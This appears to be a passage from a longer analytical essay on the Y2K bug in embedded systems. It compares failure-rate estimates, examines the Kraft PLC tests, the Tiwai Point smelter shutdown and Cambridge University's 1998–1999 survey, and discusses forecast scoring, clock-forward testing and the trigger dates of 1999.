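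At a Gartner symposium, research director Andy Kyte said embedded systems did not pose the Armageddon-like threat described in the press. Tech Monitor reported his failure rates for different kinds of device. More than 80 percent of all silicon devices were simple microcontrollers, like those in washing machines and door chimes. These rarely had a real-time clock, and Kyte put their chance of failure at one in 100,000. His rates for more complex devices were far higher.

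Thomas quotes the British figures from a February 1998 brochure by Action 2000, the government's awareness campaign. The brochure reported 1997 research in which about 5 percent of embedded systems failed Y2K compliance tests, meaning that they did not handle dates in 2000 as a standard required. In the United States, The New York Review of Books reported in 1999 that most estimates put 1 to 2 percent of devices and systems at risk of date errors.

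| Source | Rate | Percentage of what | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 0.001% | Simple microcontrollers | Failure |
| Gartner | Under 0.25% | Processors that get the date from a clock elsewhere | Failure |
| Gartner | 7% | Microprocessors with a clock on the same board | Temporary odd behaviour |
| Gartner | 2% | Microprocessors with a clock on the same board | Persistent problems |
| Gartner | At least 35% | Large embedded systems | Some data processed wrongly |
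| Action 2000 | 5% | Embedded systems of all kinds | Failing a compliance test |
| Action 2000 | 15% | Embedded systems in manufacturing | "Failure", overall |
| Action 2000 | 50–80% | More sophisticated embedded systems | "Failure" |
| Senate committee, projection of late 1998 and early 1999 | 2–3% | "Embedded chips" | Not defined |
| Senate committee, tests of late 1999 | 0.001% | "Embedded chips" | Not defined |

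Most of these figures could be right at once. Kyte's 35 percent referred to large systems such as telephone networks and petrochemical plants, each of which contains many chips and might misprocess some data without stopping. Applying it to 50 billion chips to forecast 17.5 billion failures would therefore be a mistake.

The Senate committee did not give a denominator for either figure, so both are hard to interpret. The 2 to 3 percent is close to Gartner's rate of persistent problems in microprocessors with their own clocks, and the 0.001 percent equals Gartner's rate for simple microcontrollers. This may be a coincidence, but if the earlier figure described chips with clocks and the later one described all chips, much of the fall came from the change of denominator.

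An overall failure rate of 0.001 percent would mean 500,000 failures among 50 billion chips. If 80 percent of those chips are microcontrollers and one in 100,000 of them fails, microcontrollers account for 400,000 failures, which leaves 100,000 for everything more complex. If 2 percent of microprocessors with their own clocks had persistent problems, the world could have at most 5 million of these microprocessors. That seems too few, given that Ganssle (1998), an embedded-systems engineer, wrote that manufacturers had shipped millions of clock chips with two-digit years. So if the committee meant all chips, either Gartner's 2 percent was probably too high or the committee was counting only more serious failures.

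Repairs may also have lowered the later figure. By the last quarter of 1999, owners had replaced or repaired many of the worst devices, and the committee did not say whether the tests included those devices. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the equipment had been safe all along.

### From a date to a stopped service

A date fault in a device stops a service only if four conditions hold. The device must keep or receive a date, its program must use the date, the program must mishandle the year 2000, and the error must be serious enough to stop the service. The probability of a stoppage is then

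P(stops) = P(has date) × P(uses it | has date) × P(mishandles 2000 | uses it) × P(stops | mishandles 2000)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability after the first applies only to devices that meet the earlier conditions, which is why the denominators matter.

The food company Kraft supplied unusually good data for this calculation. According to a 1999 bulletin from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which Thomas reproduces, Kraft tested the 832 PLCs in its manufacturing systems. About 10 percent (83) had some function that involved dates, which roughly covers the first two conditions. Of those, 4 percent, or about three controllers, had a problem with 2000. The problems were in a subtraction routine and included some leap-day errors. About 0.4 percent of all the PLCs therefore had a fault (0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004).

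The fourth probability depends on what the equipment does. Kraft classed every PLC as mission critical because an error could leave food undercooked and force the company to shut down the process. Kraft's fourth probability was close to 1, so the chance that a given PLC would stop production was about the same as the fault rate, 0.4 percent. In a hypothetical plant with the same fault rate, where only one faulty controller in ten would stop production, the chance would be 0.04 percent.

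Three faults are too few to estimate a rate precisely. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for three in 832 is about 0.07 to 1 percent, and it assumes that the faults are independent. If the three controllers used the same faulty subtraction routine, Kraft had found one mistake three times, and the uncertainty is larger.

Kraft's 0.4 percent fault rate for PLCs is useful for estimating the risk in similar factories. Applying it to 50 billion chips would give a bad forecast of 200 million faults, because PLCs are industrial computers and far more likely to use dates than the chip in a door chime.

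### How the estimates came out too high

Some people confused chips with systems. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *The Hidden Threat of Embedded Systems* said it would treat the various terms for microprocessors as interchangeable with "embedded systems". Suppose that 500 million systems contain 50 billion chips, and that 2 percent of the systems will fail. That makes 10 million failures, but applying the 2 percent to the chips gives a forecast of 1 billion.

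The same article reported that the airline KLM had found more than 120 onboard chips that were not Y2K compliant, but did not explain what the chips did. It asked readers to imagine losing engines and navigation at 35,000 feet. The New York Review of Books pointed out that aircraft systems generally track accumulated operating time rather than the calendar date, so most had no reason to fail at midnight.

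More importantly, people confused failing a compliance test with ceasing to work. Kopp distinguished a "beancounting failure", such as a misdated log, from a "system functional failure", in which the equipment may crash or hang. The British figure of 5 percent counted failed compliance tests, which could include both. Compliance may also have been too broad a measure for some purposes. According to Thomas, some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained any form of clock, so an owner who relied on certificates would have to treat it as suspect.

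Michael De Coursey, who was responsible for the compliance of 14,000 items of medical equipment in Auckland's public hospitals, told the New Zealand Herald that none of the equipment threatened patients. Staff put luminescent labels on non-compliant items and usually only had to reset the date. Meanwhile, the US Food and Drug Administration had listed 4,053 high-risk medical products from 214 manufacturers. De Coursey had an interest in reporting good news, and the FDA's list did not show how many of those products a given hospital owned. But a hospital that tested its own equipment learned much more about its patients' safety than the list could tell it.

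Compliance tests could also make equipment look safer than it was. Process Engineering's *Leap Year of Faith*, written before the rollover, warned that a flawed device might keep running with the wrong date and pass it to a second device, which would then shut down. An engineer who watched only the first device would see nothing serious. The article cites a Health and Safety Executive survey in which nobody could find the source of the problem in 53 percent of systems identified as non-compliant, so their owners could not tell whether it would stop the machinery.

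Forecasters could also overestimate failures by treating suspect devices as typical. Engineers had limited time, so they sensibly tested the equipment most likely to have a fault. If Kraft had tested only the 83 PLCs that used dates, it would have found the same three faults but a failure rate of 4 percent. Applying that rate to all 832 would have led it to predict 33 faulty controllers. Readers could make the same mistake by applying the British figure of 50 to 80 percent, which described sophisticated systems, to all systems.

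Reports of failures were a biased sample for a similar reason. The December 1997 article in Turley's magazine ended by asking readers to write in with examples of embedded systems with the fault. This is a reasonable way to collect warnings but not to estimate a failure rate, because few people write in about systems that work.

Estimates could also become more alarming as they were passed on. Kyte predicted that "just 7%" of microprocessors with their own clocks would show temporary problems, according to Tech Monitor. The New Zealand Herald reported this as "at least 7 per cent". It also applied Kyte's 35 percent estimate for large systems to the rollover, though that estimate covered the whole period through 2001. Nobody recorded how much each of these mistakes contributed to the 2 to 3 percent projection, but any of the larger ones could have inflated an estimate tenfold or more.

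### Engineers who expected little trouble

Many people who built embedded systems doubted the high estimates from the start. Turley argued in 1997 that most devices ignore the year because they don't need it. A lift controller may need to distinguish weekdays from weekends, but it works the same way every year. If it miscalculated the day of the week, it might run its weekday schedule on Saturday 1 January 2000, which would annoy people without stranding them. Turley expected the bigger problem to be scheduling all the maintenance.

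The case for PLCs was similar. In Control Engineering's *Year 2000* (1998), Bob Brown of the consultancy Bluegrass Year 2000 said most would be unaffected because they worked with elapsed time. A controller that opens a valve for 30 seconds, for example, doesn't need to know the date. Gartner's Dan Miklovic added that most PLCs had not used real-time clocks until recently. He was more concerned about instruments that used the date to calculate when they next needed recalibrating. At Fisher-Rosemount, which made industrial control systems, the manager in charge of Y2K told IndustryWeek that a vast number of its products "dont care at all what century it is".

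These engineers were largely right, and their reasoning matches the first two conditions in the calculation above. A forecaster who asked in early 1998 what share of devices used a calendar date would have had good reason to reject a 2 percent failure rate for all chips.

Customers also had good reasons to keep testing despite manufacturers' assurances. Manufacturers had an interest in reassuring them, and could speak only for the equipment as they had sold it. Rockwell Automation told Control Engineering that most of its PLC models were free of problems, but that customers' own programmers might have removed two digits of the year to save memory. Schneider Automation told users of its models with two-digit years to check that their programs did not subtract or divide dates. This warning was sensible, since Kraft's faults were in a subtraction routine.

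The consequences of failure also depended on where the device was. Turley could reasonably call a lift fault benign in an office, but Heathrow Airport told Thomas it would have to close if its lifts failed. The International Y2K Cooperation Center agreed in its 1999 bulletin that many PLCs would be unaffected, but warned that those with the fault tended to fail catastrophically, because they had little memory to spare for handling errors.

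In October 1998, Ganssle wrote that some embedded code was surely broken, but that it seemed unlikely the power grid would shut down or planes would fall from the sky. Ganssle admitted not knowing how large the problem was and worried that small failures might combine unpredictably. In Process Engineering, Andy Nurse, who managed embedded systems for Action 2000, compared the problem to "a minefield with maybe just one mine in it". If Nurse was right, an owner could not use a low average failure rate to work out which machine was safe to leave alone.

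### What electric utilities found

Power companies had many embedded systems and strong reasons to test them. GAO's *Year 2000 Readiness of the Electric Power Industry* reported that virtually all the computer systems that monitored and controlled the American grid used embedded processors, as did many of the circuit breakers and relays they controlled. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem considered these processors a greater concern for the industry than its ordinary business software.

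The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, collected results from more than 3,000 power distributors. In January 1999 it reported that tests so far had found mostly minor effects, such as wrong dates in logs and on monitor displays, and nothing that would cause a blackout. Enterprise Systems Journal's *NERC Report Says Power Grid Safe from Y2K* (1999) also cites NERC's finding that more than half of mission-critical power systems were free of possible Y2K problems, up from 44 percent at the end of November. By NERC's final quarterly report, utilities had repaired and tested over 99 percent of systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Power Systems Ready for Y2K*.

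NERC's January report addressed the fourth condition by distinguishing a wrong date on a screen from a loss of electricity. NERC's results came from utilities reporting on themselves and do not give a failure rate for individual chips. When the report appeared, forecasters were still projecting that 2 to 3 percent of chips would fail. That projection and NERC's finding could both have been true if most of the failures were wrong dates in logs. NERC's finding was much more useful than the percentage for deciding whether to expect a blackout, although links between the power and telephone networks remained a separate worry.

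### Faults that stopped machinery

Some embedded date faults were serious. IndustryWeek reported that a Unilever production line shut down when the printer that put sell-by dates on products could not handle the year 2000. Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault in the field equipment that activated its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles. Thomas notes that the fault would have prevented the system from firing.

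The best-known case was an aluminium smelter that shut down on 31 December 1996 because of a leap-year error rather than a missing century. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center's bulletin, the control program subtracted the number of days already counted from 366 and accepted only a positive answer. The result was 1 on the last day of an ordinary year, but on the 366th day of 1996 it was 0, and the whole system shut down.

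Accounts differ on which smelter it was. The bulletin places the shutdown in Western Australia, then calls it the New Zealand plant, and adds that a sister plant in Tasmania escaped by switching to manual control. *Computer-Related Risks* (Neumann, 1995) gives a more detailed account in a section updated until 2000. It identifies the smelter as Tiwai Point in New Zealand and reports that the same program failed two hours later at Bell Bay in Tasmania, where the clocks were two hours behind. IndustryWeek also names Tiwai Point, and Gifford, in the New Zealand Herald, agrees that both smelters crashed. The bulletin is therefore probably wrong that the shutdown was in Western Australia and that the Tasmanian plant escaped.

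Gifford dates the crash to midnight on 30 December, but this may not be a real disagreement. A program that could not handle the 366th day would be expected to fail when that day began, at the midnight between 30 and 31 December.

At Tiwai Point, all the smelting lines stopped. Staff fixed the problem that afternoon, but by then five of the smelter's aluminium production cells had overheated beyond repair. Replacing them cost more than NZ$1 million. Comalco, the company behind both smelters, had written the program itself. This was a small common-mode failure, because one mistake copied to two sites stopped both on the same date. A test that checked only the change from 1999 to 2000 would not have revealed the mistake, because the next 366th day was 31 December 2000.

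Faults like this explain why owners of critical equipment kept looking even if they believed the low estimates. The oil company with 40,000 microprocessors should expect 800 failures at a rate of 2 percent and 0.4 at 0.001 percent. Even the lower rate means a 33 percent chance of at least one failure, if failures are independent. Whether that justifies a search depends on what the failure would do. BP Exploration's consultants found an error on its oil platforms that would have caused significant disruption, and the company told them that finding it had justified the entire Y2K programme.

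Finding faulty processors became easier as owners learned where to look. In its final report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) recalled that no one initially knew where in power plants, lifts or chemical plants they might be. The serious risks turned out to be confined to a few situations, so organisations that started late could check those first instead of testing everything.

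## The Cambridge University survey of 1998–1999

Few organisations published what they found when they checked their equipment for the date fault. Cambridge University was an exception. Ross Anderson, a member of its Y2K committee, wrote up the results three weeks before the rollover. He taught computer security and software engineering there and had earlier worked in security at a bank. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) contains a forecast from July 1998, the results of a survey of the whole university, and a revised forecast dated 11 December 1999. Because the paper was written before the rollover, readers can see how the evidence changed the forecast without wondering whether hindsight had improved it.

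### The forecast of July 1998

Anderson gave the first forecast at a seminar for the university's departments, institutes and colleges. It concerned what might happen outside the university.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Serious national disruption, such as power cuts of over 48 hours or a failure of the banking system | 5% |
| Lesser but significant disruption, such as the loss of local utilities in some parts of the country | 15% |
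| Disruption caused indirectly by business failures abroad | 60% |
| No measurable damage to the economy | 20% |

These were rough numbers, and Anderson meant the 5 percent only as an order of magnitude, high enough to justify a contingency plan. The 60 percent covered problems such as a shortage of memory chips from the Far East, but he thought failures abroad would most likely affect Cambridge by ending the long rise in share prices, as Yardeni had predicted.

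The evidence at the time was contradictory. Similar organisations were spending such different amounts on repairs that some had to be badly wrong, but it was hard to tell which. BT and Unilever were each spending at least £100 million, while similar firms with similar equipment in South Korea and the Czech Republic were doing nothing. Anderson's local water company was spending about £30 million, and a comparable one in the north of England was spending about one percent of that.

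Anderson had something like a base rate for how firms cope without computers. In the early 1990s, an IRA bomb at Bishopsgate in London destroyed the computer systems of hundreds of businesses. Some banks could not reach their data for days because their main and backup sites were both inside the police cordon. Yet there were no reports of a firm going out of business, although companies selling disaster-recovery services had long claimed that the average firm would soon fail without its computers. This was good evidence that firms can improvise for a few days, but everyone else was working normally and could help, as in the General Motors stoppage.

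### What the departments found

After the seminar, each department's Y2K officer listed its systems, marked the critical ones and tested them. Where a test was impossible or risky, the officer asked the supplier. The university had about 7,000 staff, and its equipment ranged from office computers to particle accelerators. When the results came back in early 1999, most systems were fine. Anderson sorted the faulty ones into five categories:

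- Most, chiefly personal computers, would work again once somebody reset the date by hand after the rollover.
- Some would fail in ways that their users thought unimportant. A 24-hour heart recorder would put the wrong date on its tape, but doctors interpreted the tape straight away and kept only the report.
- A few were instruments that researchers had built themselves. A late repair would inconvenience nobody else.
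- Some would have failed without software patches, which the suppliers delivered in time. All the affected major equipment, such as the magnetic resonance scanners, was in this category.
- Some would fail and could not be patched, so the university replaced them. They included several radiation counters, two door-access systems and three intruder alarms.

Anderson concluded that none of these faults would have seriously harmed the university's operations, even if everyone had ignored them until January 2000. The argument is convincing for the equipment that the university replaced, because each item had a workaround. If an electronic door system failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary metal lock in half an hour.

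The most worrying fault was in the central accounting system. A project to replace it was running late, so staff patched the old system. This left several departments with faulty systems that the replacement should have made unnecessary. Those departments could run two copies of the old software, one for orders up to mid-December and one for orders from January. They could also go back to paper, as Anderson's laboratory, for example, wrote only 200 to 300 cheques a month.

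The argument is less convincing for the equipment that needed patches. Anderson excluded this equipment when looking for potential catastrophes because the manufacturers had supplied the patches anyway. But they had done so because somebody had found the faults and, as Anderson noted, customers would surely have sued otherwise. The survey therefore shows only that Cambridge had little left to do once its suppliers had done their work, not that the faults were harmless.

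The returns also contained errors. Some departments wanted to replace models of computer that others planned just to reset, and one asked for a new microwave oven for its staff room. Anderson reasonably took this as a sign that the returns exaggerated the problem. But that applies only to the reported faults, and the survey could not count faults that everybody had missed.

On a web page written after the rollover, Anderson put the university's total Y2K spending at under £200,000, less than 0.1 percent of its annual turnover. The Computer Laboratory had done little to prepare its own machines, and only the accounting system for its supercomputer seemed to have broken. Before the rollover, Anderson had already concluded that it was rational for the average small firm to fix on failure, leaving its systems alone and repairing only what broke.

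### Compliance letters from suppliers

Cambridge could properly assess only the software it had written or had the source code for. For most other systems it relied on letters from suppliers, which Anderson described as "crafted by lawyers to give no bankable assurance at all". In a typical letter, the company said it believed its products were compliant, declined to guarantee it, and added that it depended on electricity and telephones like everyone else.

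Lawyers were advising companies to limit what they said in reply to Y2K inquiries. FindLaw's *Planning for the Year 2000 Issue* advised them to answer only when the law or an important business relationship required it, and then "as narrowly as possible", avoiding any words that might create a warranty. Some British law firms recommended not answering at all, according to Process Engineering's *An Inquisitor Calls* (2000). Hansard (1998), the official record of debates, shows that in June 1998 the minister responsible for Y2K told Parliament that several government departments were still struggling to get answers from their computer suppliers.

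A letter like this is very weak evidence that a product is sound, because a supplier would send it whether or not the product had a fault. Suppose that 5 percent of products are faulty, and that suppliers send the standard letter for 95 percent of sound products and 90 percent of faulty ones. The share of faulty products among those with a letter is then 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.9025), or 4.7 percent, compared with 5 percent among all products.

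Specific answers were much more useful. GAO reported in September 1998 that the US veterans' health service had written repeatedly to its medical equipment suppliers and heard from 73 percent of 1,490 manufacturers. Most manufacturers with faulty products reported wrong dates on displays or printouts, which staff could work around. But one reported that a computer for planning radiation treatment could miscalculate the strength of the radioactive source, resulting in a dangerous dose for the patient. The health service found three facilities using it and arranged to take it out of service.

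In Britain, hundreds of hospitals and research institutes each wrote to the same manufacturers. The government's Medical Devices Agency had refused to collect the answers centrally because it could not verify them and thought it irresponsible to pass on unverified claims. The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did publish what manufacturers told it. It also referred hospitals to manufacturers' websites, where GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) found that the information ranged from general assurances to details of each make and model. The FDA's approach seems better because it let hospitals see unverified claims and decide how much to discount them.

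### How far the sample carries

Forecasters had no earlier rollover to study, but they could examine a sample of the systems about to go through this one. Cambridge had somewhat over 150 departments, institutes and colleges, and Anderson found no serious faults. How low does this imply the rate of serious faults was elsewhere?

Surgeons face the same question when none of their patients has yet had a particular complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended using 3/*n* as the approximate upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for an event's probability after *n* cases without it. For 150 cases, that limit is 2 percent. If the true rate were 2 percent, the chance of finding no serious faults in 150 independent organisations would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 percent, and it would be lower at any higher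 rate.

The 2 percent is an upper limit, so using it as an estimate can lead to absurd results. For a million firms, it would give a forecast of 20,000 serious failures, even though the survey found none. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious limits may backfire when people use them in later calculations. They recommend combining the zero count with whatever else is known, which for Y2K could include how many devices used a date.

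The calculation also assumes that the departments are independent, but they bought many of the same products from the same suppliers. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) gives a formula for the effect of such correlation. If the correlation between every pair of units is ρ, then *N* units provide only as much information as *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. A correlation of 0 means that a fault in one department does not help predict faults in the others, and 1 means that either all of them have it or none do. The correlations in this table are invented, and the limits are approximate.

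| Correlation between departments | Equivalent number of independent departments | Upper limit on the rate of serious faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 60 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between departments, which would be hard to notice, makes the survey only about as informative as a survey of nine independent departments. But shared suppliers also help a forecaster. If a common model of computer needed only a date reset at Cambridge, the same was probably true in other offices.

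This doesn't help with rare or custom-built systems. Three of the American veterans' health service's 711 facilities used the dangerous radiation planning computer, and a random sample of 150 facilities would have missed all three about half the time. Other manufacturers also reported faults. GAO later reviewed 35,446 medical products on manufacturers' websites and found 4,445 listed as noncompliant, according to *HCFA: More work needed to avert Y2K problems*. Most of those faults may have been trivial, but a survey of Cambridge's size could easily have missed a few dangerous ones among so many.

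Anderson argued that the university's variety might make it more informative than a random sample of the same size. This is plausible for small and medium-sized organisations, which many of its departments and colleges resemble. The argument does not extend to a bank or a power grid, which can depend on one large system that has to work every day. Cambridge, by contrast, could send its students home if the power or water failed in January and teach the term later, as it had done several times during outbreaks of plague.

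The July forecast was mostly about power, banking and foreign suppliers, none of which the survey examined. The survey gave Anderson good reason to worry less about small firms, and some reason to expect workarounds elsewhere. Tests by outsiders on a random sample across sectors would have been more relevant. In the June 1998 debate in Hansard, the MP Derek Wyatt suggested something close to this, a practice day that autumn for systems in 10 percent of government agencies. The minister promised to look into it, and said a Cabinet sub-committee had recommended random testing with outside experts.

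### What Anderson still feared in December 1999

By December, Anderson thought many things might break but few would matter much. Several earlier trigger dates had passed quietly, adding to the reassurance from the survey. Anderson still thought Britain might lose a high street business or two, air transport could be mildly chaotic for a few months, and there would be some major failures at industrial plants, with the deadliest probably abroad. The disruption in January was milder than Anderson had predicted.

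Banks remained a concern. Anderson had heard rumours that at least one British clearing bank was deceiving itself about its readiness. Regulators usually deal with a failing bank by getting a stronger one to take it over, which would be much harder if the failing bank's computers did not work.

Anderson thought the main direct risk to Britain had been public panic. One medical practice began giving vulnerable patients 90 days' supply of medicine at a time instead of 30. This was sensible for a single practice, but supplies would quickly have run out if every practice had done it. By December he thought it was too late for such a run on medicines, partly because patients typically waited six days to see a doctor.

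Governments could panic too. Britain had a scheme for cutting off ordinary telephone subscribers in an emergency so that officials could make calls. When the authorities last used it, after IRA bomb threats at the Aintree racecourse, the army's bomb disposal team could not use its mobile phones because it had forgotten to register them. Anderson feared that using the scheme at the rollover would convince people that disaster had struck, cut off the data lines on which businesses relied, and eventually cause failures at the electricity companies, which depended on telecommunications more than on any other outside service. No survey of equipment could have measured this risk, because the scheme could cause these problems even if every computer handled the date correctly.

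The press was more interested in the earlier warnings. Before the rollover, The Irish Times' *Q. Are you still banging on about Y2K?* reported Anderson's 5 and 15 percent estimates and a plan to stockpile food and fuel, but not the 20 percent chance of no measurable damage. When the university sent its reassuring findings to more than 400 media organisations in December, it got four radio interviews. Someone who judged expert opinion by the newspapers would therefore have thought it gloomier than it was.

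### Scoring a forecast of a single event

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised a score for weather forecasts that also works for forecasts with several possible outcomes. For each outcome, take the forecast probability and subtract 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it did not. Then square the differences and add them up. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. If "no measurable damage" is what happened, Anderson's July forecast scores

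0.05² + 0.15² + 0.60² + (0.20 − 1)² = 1.025

Someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome 25 percent would have scored 0.75, so Anderson did worse than equal guesses. (The scores given earlier for Yardeni counted only one of two outcomes. On Brier's scale they double, so the 70 percent forecast scores 0.98, against 0.5 for an even guess.)

The poor score comes mainly from the 60 percent probability given to business failures abroad. Anderson did much better on whether Britain would suffer disruption of its own, giving a total of 20 percent to serious or lesser disruption. Scored as a yes-or-no question, that forecast gets 0.08, compared with 0.5 for an even guess. Grouping the outcomes this way after the event is a little generous, but this is the question most people would have wanted answered.

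It is also debatable which outcome happened. Brier's score requires outcomes that cannot occur together, but power cuts at home and business failures abroad could easily have happened together. BBC News' *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* lists failed card payments and wrong Down's syndrome test results for more than 150 pregnant women. These harms were real but far too small to show up in national economic figures, so "no measurable damage to the economy" still seems the best fit.

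Even an undisputed score would be little evidence of Anderson's skill. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines calibration for any set of forecasts as the probabilities adding up to the number of events that occur. For a single forecast of 20 percent, the sum is 0.2 but the number of events can only be 0 or 1, so even a good forecaster can't meet this definition.

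Errors become visible with more forecasts. Brier checked 85 forecasts of rain and found that when forecasters gave a chance of 80 percent or more, it rained only half the time. A single day's weather could not have revealed this overconfidence. Grimmer and colleagues calculated how long it would take to recognise a good forecaster of US presidential elections. After one election, a forecaster who is right 75 percent of the time has only a 37.5 percent chance of being ahead of a coin-flipper. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes 24 elections, or 96 years.

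The rollover happened only once, but forecasters could have made predictions about many smaller events before it, such as whether a given controller would pass its test or a supplier would deliver a patch by June. The results would at least have exposed forecasters who regularly assumed that a machine showing the wrong date would stop working. A good record would not have proved that someone could forecast a national breakdown, because that also depends on how failures combine.

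## Clock-forward tests and early trigger dates

Owners could check their equipment before 2000 with a clock-forward test, in which they set a system's clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999, or another date of interest, and watched what happened. Date faults could also appear in normal operation on certain days, called trigger dates, several of which fell in 1999. The Australian economist John Quiggin later argued that the evidence against a serious threat was already decisive by mid-1999.

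### Moving the clock forward

In mid-1997 Chrysler shut down its Sterling Heights assembly plant and turned the clocks to 31 December 1999. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center's bulletin, which Thomas reproduces, the security system shut down completely and nobody could enter or leave. The time clocks also failed, so Chrysler could not have paid its workers. The company's chairman, Robert Eaton, mentioned no fault in the machinery that built the cars. An engineer who had checked only the assembly line would have missed the security failure, which would have stopped production by keeping workers out.

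A Swedish nuclear utility tried the same thing in mid-1998, expecting no disruption. When it set the reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, they could not recognise the date, so they shut the reactor down. This was probably more of a threat to the electricity supply than to safety, since a reactor with faulty controls ought to shut down. Europhysics News (1999) quotes a January 1999 statement by NERC, the power industry body, that no nuclear facility had found a Y2K problem that would have stopped its safety systems from shutting down the plant.

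The Millennium Dome in London was due to hold a reception for important guests on 31 December 1999. Testers set its systems to 23:55 on that date, and when the clocks reached midnight, errors scrolled off the console too fast to read. The number of errors does not show how many separate faults there were, because one wrong date can produce an error in every program that reads it.

Thomas told these stories to show that the fault was real, and they do, but they can't provide a failure rate because they describe only failures. Later tests were often meant to confirm finished repairs instead. Many nuclear utilities were running such simulations by spring 1999, as Tokyo Electric Power did in April. A plant that passed then might well have failed two years earlier.

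### What a moved clock cannot show

A clock-forward test covers only the dates that somebody thinks of trying. On 31 December 2000, 13 long-distance trains and 16 airport express trains in Norway failed to start because their on-board electronics did not recognise the date. IT World Canada reported that the trains had been through the normal Y2K checks, but nobody had tested that date. Engineers got the trains running by setting their clocks back to 1 December, which gave the railway and the manufacturer a month to find a permanent repair. The date was the 366th day of the year, which had also stopped the aluminium smelters in 1996. V. P. Anderson, a writer on occupational safety, had included it in a list of dates to watch.

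A short test also covers only the programs that run during it. *Where have all the Y2K bugs gone?* (CIOL, 2000) reports that Gartner expected faults to spike on the first daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly runs of the year. A test that starts at 23:55 and ends the next morning will miss a program that runs at the end of the month.

The largest gap in clock-forward testing was between firms. Chrysler could move the clocks in its own plant, but not those of its suppliers, its bank or the power company. If a factory with its clocks set two years ahead sends an order dated January 2000, the supplier's computer may reject it only because the date is so far off. That rejection does not show how the computer will treat the same order in January 2000. According to Computerworld's *Y2K glitches rise*, a partner of the American retailer Sears put date-sensitive code into an ordering system they shared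 before the rollover, and for a few days Sears could not schedule orders with the manufacturer. Testing only its own machines would not have warned Sears. Firms could test in pairs, but a group of 100 firms has 4,950 possible pairs.

A system that had passed a test could also become unready when its software was updated. Gartner found in early 1999 that 6 percent of new commercial software releases were not ready for 2000, even though the versions they replaced had been. ESJ's *Survey* (1999) reports that Cap Gemini found date faults in almost 10 percent of the repaired code it checked. Many firms responded by banning changes to their systems. Most of the North American clients in an informal Gartner poll planned to freeze their mainframes after September 1999, some until March 2000.

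Some systems were too important or too complex to test at all. When Ross Anderson asked experts in the electricity industry where the danger was, some worried about meters and switchgear in remote substations, which engineers could not reach in time. Others worried about the large central systems that dispatch power, because they thought nobody could test those in advance.

### The trigger dates of 1999

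Real trigger dates had some of what the tests lacked. Everybody reached them together, with suppliers, banks and power companies all connected as usual.

Some programs had to handle dates in 2000 long before the rollover. Ross Anderson learned this in 1986 while working for a clearing bank that was about to install accounting software with two-digit years. The bank's computer security manager predicted that 180-day deposits would fail first, 180 days before the millennium, followed by 90-day deposits and then, at the rollover, ordinary current accounts. On that schedule, the 180-day deposits would fail on 5 July 1999 and the 90-day deposits on 3 October.

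| Date in 1999 | Why systems might fail |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Some programs used 99 to mark the end of a file |
| July | Many organisations began their 2000 fiscal year, and six-month forecasts reached 2000 |
| 21–22 August | The week counter in the GPS satellite navigation system returned to zero |
| 9 September | Some programs used a string of 9s to mark the end of a file |
| October | The US government and a third of US companies began their 2000 fiscal year, and three-month forecasts reached 2000 |
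| Late December | Programs that looked a few days ahead reached 2000 |

These dates were not equally informative, and a quiet 9 September should have offered little reassurance. The press made much of the date, 9/9/99, but a program that stores year, month and day in six digits would record it as 990909, which does not match a marker of 999999. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) called the predictions for that day purely speculative. Singapore's government expected no major trouble either, and the country's technology regulator suggested that agencies use the day to rehearse their plans for 31 December (IMDA, 1999).

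The GPS date involved a real overflow, but of the week number rather than the year. The system stored the week number in ten binary digits, so the count ran from 0 to 1,023 and then restarted. A receiver's success with this rollover was no evidence of how it, or any other system, would handle a two-digit year.

The fiscal years were a much better test because they made ordinary accounting and planning software use dates in 2000. In Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999), Gartner's Lou Marcoccio predicted many errors starting in July and another increase in October. Marcoccio later estimated that firms would process nine times as many transactions involving the year 2000 in the last quarter of 1999 as in the last quarter of 1998.

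On 11 December 1999, Ross Anderson noted that 1 January, 9 September and the days 180, 90 and 30 days before the millennium had all passed "without even a ripple". In the last days of the month, card terminals made by Racal Electronics and supplied by HSBC failed in shops across Britain. The terminals checked transactions four working days ahead, and when that window reached 2000, they began to reject valid cards. The failure affected thousands of retailers, who claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

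Visa had earlier found a related fault in 10 percent of card machines, which could not handle cards expiring after 1999. It asked its member banks to stop issuing such cards temporarily, which gave owners more time to repair the machines. The fault in the Racal terminals could not be delayed this way because it was triggered by the calendar date rather than the date on the card. The terminals were also all the same make, so thousands failed at once with no earlier sign of the fault.

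### Quiggin's inference from a quiet year

If failures were going to be spread over several years, the early ones should indicate how bad the later ones would be. Gartner published several estimates of how the failures would be spread. The earliest one below comes from Route Fifty, and the next two come from Computerworld's *Y2K failures to increase soon, says Gartner* (1999) and *Y2K effects last throughout 2000* (1999). The last is the one Quiggin used, which he took from a January 2000 article.

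| Date of Gartner's figures | Share of failures in 1999 | Within about two weeks of the rollover | During 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | 25%, mostly in the second half | 10% | 55% |
| May 1999 | 25% (all failures before 2000) | 8% | 55% |
| Autumn 1999 | 25% in the last quarter alone | Not given | 55% |
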